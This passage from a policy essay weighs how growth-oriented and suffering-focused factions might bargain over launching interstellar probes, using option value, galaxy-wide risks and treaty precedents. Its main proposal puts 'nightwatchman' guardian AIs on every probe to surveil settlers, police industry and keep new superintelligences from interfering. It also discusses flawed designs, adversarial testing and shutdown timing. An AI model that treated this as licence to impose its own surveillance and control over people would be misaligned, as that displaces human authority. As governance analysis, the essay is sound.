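Fearon also mentions an old diplomatic practice called compensation. A state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make matching gains, so that they had less reason to attack before it became too strong. Similarly, the growth side could give its opponents more control over the launch sites as it became able to launch more probes. But the opponents might then be unable to commit credibly to the bargain.

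### Conditions that keep rising

In 1939, Stalin wanted Finland to hand over some tiny islands that he seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they didn't trust him to stop there, and the islands would have put him in a better position to demand more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to credibly promise restraint may have contributed to a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

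The growth side has similar reason to worry about its own concessions. Once opponents have a key to the launch sites, they can use it to demand a stricter welfare guarantee than they first accepted. By then the growth side cannot recover the years it has already waited. In the illustrative bargain, it would rather wait up to another 56 million years than face the same 1 percent risk of being blocked, and its opponents could exploit that willingness repeatedly.

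The growth-oriented side may also be unable to tell why the demand has changed. New research might have shown that the old standard was too weak, or opponents might be exaggerating their doubts to get more time. This resembles Fearon's other main explanation for war, that governments hold private information and gain by misrepresenting it. A standard that people can test without relying on either side's word would make such exaggeration harder.

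An outside authority could reassure both sides by preventing early launches and refusing extra demands. Haqq-Misra expects some or all of the main spacefaring states to oppose any new organisation with authority over them, but treats this as a working hypothesis that later politics could overturn. The United States and several other countries have stayed out of the UN Law of the Sea Convention, partly because it gives an international body powers over the deep seabed. If the hypothesis holds, a coalition of the same governments that are making the bargain would have to enforce it.

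### What waiting keeps open

People can choose between waiting and launching only until they launch. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed an economic version of this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for projects that permanently alter nature. Postponing such a project can make sense even if its expected benefits exceed its costs, because people may learn that they would rather have kept the land as it was.

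Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives an example with two dates. A project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or 0, with equal odds, and people learn which before the second date. If they go ahead now, they gain on average

0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1.

If they wait, they can go ahead only when the news is good. They then gain 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.5. Waiting also has a cost, which Traeger represents by multiplying later gains by a discount factor, β. People should wait if

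1.5β > 1,

or β is more than two-thirds. For a launch, β can stand for the chance that people are still able to launch after the wait. If the waiting risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, that chance falls to two-thirds after about 4,000 years.

Of the 1.5β, people would get β by going ahead at the second date whatever they had learned. The other 0.5β, which economists call quasi-option value, comes from being able to cancel after bad news. This value isn't always enough to justify waiting. If β is 0.6, the information is worth 0.3, but waiting is worth only 0.9 in total, less than the 1 that people would get by going ahead now.

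The split also explains why a fixed launch date would be a poor bargain. If the growth side will launch regardless of the evidence, waiting has no quasi-option value and is worth only β, which is less than 1 if there is any risk.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, also says the argument requires a chance to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. The blog post *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues, much as MacAskill does, that people have moral errors to correct as well as scientific questions to answer, and warns that settlers could spread those errors throughout the universe.

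*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that irreversibility also comes in degrees. Launching a probe eliminates all of the option value immediately, unless the probe can accept new orders in flight, in which case some remains until it arrives.

Waiting preserves both choices only as long as civilisation survives and can still launch. A catastrophe that prevents expansion is as irreversible as a launch. Suppose someone with growth values thinks settlement has a 99 percent chance of going well and a 1 percent chance of being as bad as the good outcome would be good. Suppose also that research during the wait would reveal which, and that people would launch only if the answer was good. Waiting is then worth up to about a 1 percent chance of losing the opportunity to launch. The research therefore has the same deadlines as the growth side's limits in the illustrative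 bargain. For example, if waiting carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the research has to finish within about 100 years.

Someone with absolute suffering-focused values wouldn't accept any of these deadlines. A catastrophe that made settlement impossible would give them what they wanted, leaving aside the suffering it caused and any aliens who might take the empty galaxies. The two sides could agree on exactly how risky waiting is and still disagree about when that risk becomes a reason to launch.

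## Launch conditions: guardians on probes and limits on waiting

Nobody can reliably punish settlers in a distant galaxy, so any protection for the minds they create has to travel with the settlers. The most developed proposal is to put a guardian on every probe. The proposal is also meant to keep any single settlement from destroying all the others.

### One settlement could endanger the rest

Spreading to several worlds protects a civilisation from an asteroid or a plague, which can't reach all of them. But some disasters might spread without limit. Forethought cites a catalogue of these by Jordan Stone (2025, 2026), which includes self-copying machines that hunt down life, and vacuum decay. Physicists suspect that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, a violent enough experiment could tip a small region into a more stable one, and the change would spread at light speed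 and destroy everything it reached.

Each new settlement is one more place where such a disaster could start. If each of N settlements has a chance p per century of starting one, the chance that at least one does so within t centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

In a galaxy with 100 billion settled star systems, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster per system per century adds up to about 10 percent per century and 63 percent over a thousand years. The first few extra settlements make a civilisation safer, but billions of independent ones could doom it. Stone concludes that a system of government able to prevent these disasters must be in place before the first mission that could lead to others, because settlements will drift apart afterwards.

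The researcher Lukas Finnveden replied that interstellar travel probably won't ruin the long-term future. If the danger is predictable, he expects people to find a solution, and he expects very capable AI to be helping them long before they can settle other stars. He also thinks defenders will probably have the advantage in space, because destroying something from far away means concentrating a lot of energy on a tiny spot, and the target can dodge by moving unpredictably.

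Finnveden worries more about vacuum decay, which can't be dodged. But he pointed out that Stone's 50 percent estimate came from a survey about whether vacuum decay is possible in principle, and that respondents thought it much less likely that technology could trigger it. Stone answered that advanced enough technology can bring about anything that physics permits. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of 10^100 kilograms. Physicists can describe one, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter to build it from. He seems right that whether vacuum decay is possible and whether technology could trigger it are separate questions. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 percent chance that anyone could ever trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

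In 2026, Stone put the probability that such disasters are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 percent, depending on the day. The danger would be much smaller if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, since they would only need to agree not to destroy everything.

Even a small chance that Stone is right should matter to the growth side. If unguarded expansion has a 1 percent chance of ending in such a disaster and guardians would prevent it, then at Ord's rate the growth side should be willing to wait up to 55 million years for them. Within that limit, it concedes only the extra time that people need to make the guardians protect minds from suffering. Even that extra time may partly serve its own interests, because Stone thinks the most likely motive for deliberately destroying a galaxy would be to end astronomical suffering in it.

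### How a nightwatchman would work

AI 2040, a July 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how the United States and China might manage the arrival of superintelligence. Its supplement on space suggests putting a "nightwatchman" AI on every probe to stop colonies from seizing others' resources. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects people and enforces contracts but does little else.

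In August 2026, Forethought expanded this suggestion into a proposal with three basic rules that settlers must respect property, must not destroy the universe and must not create astronomical suffering. To remain more powerful than anything else in its star system, the nightwatchman would monitor heavy industry and make sure that any new superintelligence either shared its aims or couldn't interfere with it. It would also inspect how settlers used their computers. Every probe leaving the system would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, so the rules would spread with the settlers.

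Putting a guardian on each probe removes the need to punish settlers from a distance. If settlers in Andromeda tried to torture simulated minds, a guardian already there could stop them before they began. The guardian would also bind descendants who had never agreed to the treaty, which solves much of the commitment problem, as long as opponents of expansion can inspect the guardian before it leaves.

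Besides the time needed to choose the rules, the plan may require waiting until technology is close to its limits, so that people know what the guardians have to prevent. Slow probes, or ones that can't copy themselves, could leave earlier because they don't pose a comparable threat. The guardians have to be ready by the time anyone can build a probe that could win a race for space or set off a galaxy-wide disaster. Nobody knows how advanced such a probe would have to be.

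Forethought hopes for a level of reliability at which far less than one failure is expected across all settlements and all of the future. With 20 billion galaxies of about 100 billion stars each, keeping the expected number to 0.01 would require a failure rate of about 1 in 2 × 10^23 per star system. Forethought suggests that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might make this achievable, though testing and proof have the same limits here as they do for a welfare guarantee.

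Forethought suggests enforcing some rules more strictly than others. A few settlers who avoid galactic taxes would do little harm, while the watch for vacuum decay has to be extremely robust. The ban on suffering could tolerate more failures than that watch, because suffering in one star system doesn't spread to the next. The two sides would have to negotiate how strictly to enforce the ban, somewhere between these extremes.

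### Bad rules, shared flaws and surveillance

Forethought's first objection to its own plan is that the plan could lock in a bad code. If the code covers too much and is hard to change, it could stop moral progress. If it covers too little or is easy to change, people will find ways around it or rewrite it.

The power to amend the rules matters as much to the bargain as the rules themselves. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update every guardian, perhaps after a vote by everyone, but it does not specify who could vote. If settlers outnumber everyone else, they could eventually vote to weaken the ban on suffering. The suffering-focused side could ask for a rule that votes can only add protections, but then the growth side could never remove one that turned out to be pointless.

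The second objection is that identical guardians could share a fatal flaw. Using different designs reduces the damage from any one flaw but makes it more likely that at least one design is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 10 percent. If a single flawed guardian could let someone trigger vacuum decay, using 100 designs makes a total disaster about a hundred times as likely. For flaws that only allow suffering locally, using different designs again leaves the expected total suffering unchanged.

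Putting two guardians on each probe might work better. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an earlier essay about keeping peace on Earth, suggests that if the United States and China couldn't trust one AI, each could build its own to watch part of the world. The two sides of the bargain could adapt this idea by each designing one guardian for every probe. If the designs' flaws are independent, the chance that both are faulty is one in a million. However, both teams might rely on the same mistaken theory of which systems can suffer, and the two guardians might disagree about when to act.

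The third problem is surveillance. A guardian might have to monitor every large industrial site in its system, which some people would see as a permanent loss of freedom. A ban on suffering would also require the guardian to examine the programs that settlers run, which is more intrusive than looking for superweapons. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guardians would enforce only the narrow code.

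### Switching the guardians off

To limit this loss of freedom, Forethought suggests that the guardians could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has isolated the galaxies from each other, because vacuum decay in one could then no longer reach the rest. Most lives might come after that point, in which case only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance.

Forethought also acknowledges that this would not prevent suffering risks, which defeats the purpose for the suffering-focused side. If suffering were spread evenly over the next trillion years, guardians that switched off at isolation, in about 150 billion years, would be present for only 15 percent of it.

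The rules could expire at different times. Those against seizing territory or destroying other galaxies would no longer be needed once settlers couldn't reach their neighbours. The ban on suffering would have to continue, along with enough surveillance to enforce it. Once signals from Earth could no longer reach a galaxy, the ban would have to work there without new instructions, and any mistake still in the rules could last for as long as anyone lived there.

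### A test and someone to judge it

The guardian gives both sides something definite to wait for. A fixed launch date would prevent endless requests for a better guardian, but it would also let the growth side do nothing until the date arrived. A published test would avoid both problems if both sides agreed on it before the wait began. The test could require designers to publish the guardian's code and let hostile teams try to defeat it. Inspectors could also plant violations in settlements near the Sun and see whether the guardian caught them.

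Even a good test will have gaps. Stone assumes that the list so far covers fewer than half of the possible galaxy-wide dangers, and people may also discover new kinds of suffering. The suffering-focused side would therefore want to be able to add requirements, which revives the growth side's fear that the conditions will keep getting stricter.

An independent judge could decide whether a new danger was real and whether the guardian had passed. The night-watchman essay proposes that a panel of people or AIs interpret unclear rules, much as courts interpret laws. But a commenter on the essay points out that powerful groups have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when they could have found suitable ones. Powerful groups might accept a judge more readily if it ruled only on evidence and had no say over how the galaxies were used.

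Someone also has to stop early launches, and the essay proposes giving this job to its peacekeeping AI. Its example of a premature claim is an imaginary treaty of 1700 that gave England the rest of the Milky Way in exchange for all of Canada. People today would reject the treaty because the governments that signed it couldn't speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away. Under the essay's proposal, changing the AI's duties or retiring it would require a consensus of the world's major powers. If that rule applied to a launch ban, any one of them could prolong the wait indefinitely.

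### What the Antarctic mining ban offers

Governments have written a similar veto into the rules for Antarctica. Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), known as the Madrid Protocol, prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no time limit, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains. The rules for amending it change in 2048, 50 years after the Protocol took effect.

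Until then, amendments need the unanimous agreement of the Consultative Parties, the states with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty. From 2048, any of them can call a review conference. The conference can adopt a change by a majority that includes three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. The change takes effect only after three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties ratify it, including every state in the 1991 group, so any of those states can still block it.

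Two further clauses could serve as models for a launch treaty:

- **Binding regime.** The ban stays in place unless a binding legal regime on mining is in force, with an agreed way to decide whether mining is acceptable and under what conditions.
- **Withdrawal.** If a change adopted at a review conference has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later.

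The first clause suits the suffering-focused side because the ban can't expire merely because a set date has passed. The second addresses the growth side's fear of permanent postponement because a single holdout state can't keep the others bound to the agreement forever.

The withdrawal clause would be far more dangerous in a launch treaty. If a state left the Protocol and opened a mine, others could see the damage and might be able to stop it. But a single group that left a launch treaty could undo the whole agreement by sending self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy.

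The growth side also has reason to dislike the precedent. ASOC's *Introducing the Protocol*, a guide from a coalition of environmental groups, calls the requirements for change an extremely high bar and any change in 2048 very unlikely. In 1988, after six years of negotiation, governments had finished a convention to regulate Antarctic mining. It needed every state with a territorial claim to join, and by 1989 it was clear that some would not. Governments then banned mining altogether. Negotiators of a launch treaty could likewise complete the rules for expansion and then abandon them.

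Another Antarctic dispute shows that whichever side prefers the default can win by refusing to agree, so the treaty must say what happens if talks fail. *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) reports that the commission responsible for marine life there has failed to agree on a new reserve for the tenth year in a row. When those talks fail, the waters stay without the proposed protection, whereas the ban on mining continues when talks about mining fail.

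The Protocol has been in force for less than 30 years, and no government has yet used its review or withdrawal clauses. It is a useful source of wording but weak evidence that a ban could last for thousands of years, especially a ban on something people badly wanted to do.

### Launching in stages

Another way to limit the wait is to allow expansion in small steps. A commenter on Forethought's proposal suggests increasing people's resources tenfold, seeing what goes wrong, and then repeating this before anyone leaves the Solar System. By Ord's figures, it would take 13 or 14 such steps to get from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's entire output, and about 21 more to reach the output of every star in the reachable universe. People could test their rules through more than a third of the steps without an interstellar launch. They would see how very rich societies treated the minds they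 created, but not how settlers changed after a million years alone.

According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, AI 2040 considers a different kind of staging, with 10 percent of space resources assigned now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium, and so on. If each wait is ten times the last and nobody can launch towards a galaxy until someone owns it, the tenth share would wait ten billion years, and about 10 percent of all galaxies would become unreachable. Assigning all the remaining resources at the million-year mark would reduce the loss to about 0.01 percent.

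The essay, which is mainly about fairness, proposes assigning the first 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later. If probes had to wait for each shell to open, opening one every 2,000 years would limit expansion to half the speed of light and lose seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies. A single wait of 2,000 years before launch would lose less than one part in two million of them.

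Stages based on distance work best close to Earth. If probes stop 1,000 light-years away until people on Earth have read their reports and replied, the messages take 2,000 years. At a million light-years they take two million years, and the growth side loses about 0.04 percent of the galaxies. At a billion light-years, it would lose roughly 30 percent. Every boundary also needs guardians that can stop probes from crossing it, so staging can only supplement guardians.

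### Limiting the loss as well as the time

An agreement could end before either side wants it to. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about AI 2040, warns that an agreement to slow AI could collapse if it achieves nothing for fifty years. It notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

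The illustrative bargain shows how much this matters. Suppose an agreement has a constant yearly chance of collapse, and that everyone launches as soon as it collapses, using whatever safeguards exist by then. If it lasts L years on average and people learn on a timescale of τ years, the share of suffering it prevents is

L / (L + τ).

| Average life of the agreement | Suffering prevented if τ is 10,000 years | Suffering prevented if τ is 10 years |
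|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.02% | 17% |
| 50 years | 0.5% | 83% |
| 100 years | 1% | 91% |
| 10,000 years | 50% | 99.9% |

At the original learning rate, an agreement that lasts 50 years on average prevents less suffering than the 1 percent chance of blocking expansion that opponents give up for it. Opponents should refuse an agreement unless they expect it to last more than about a century. If superintelligent AI made learning a thousand times faster, even an agreement as fragile as past arms treaties could be worth accepting.

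Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. A launch treaty could limit the wait by capping the growth side's total expected loss from both receding galaxies and the risk of waiting. With a cap of 0.1 percent, a completely safe wait could last about 5.5 million years. A yearly risk of one in a million would shorten that to about 1,000 years, and a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would shorten it to 10 years.

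This gives the suffering-focused side a reason to help keep civilisation safe, since lower risk allows more time for research. It also gives the growth side a reason to exaggerate the danger, so the independent judge would have to estimate the risk. In the illustrative bargain, opponents need a delay of about 100 years for the deal to be worthwhile. The limit allows that only if the yearly risk is no more than about 1 in 100,000.

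Once the waiting limit is reached, the opponents should lose the right to demand a better guardian, but probes should still have to carry the best one available. The growth side would then know the most it could lose by waiting. The suffering-focused side would still risk the best available guardian not being good enough. It could ask that a guardian that had failed the test only keep its galaxy empty, as in the proposal to claim galaxies first and populate them later. The growth side would lose little by accepting that for a while, but it would want a second limit on how long the galaxies could stay empty.
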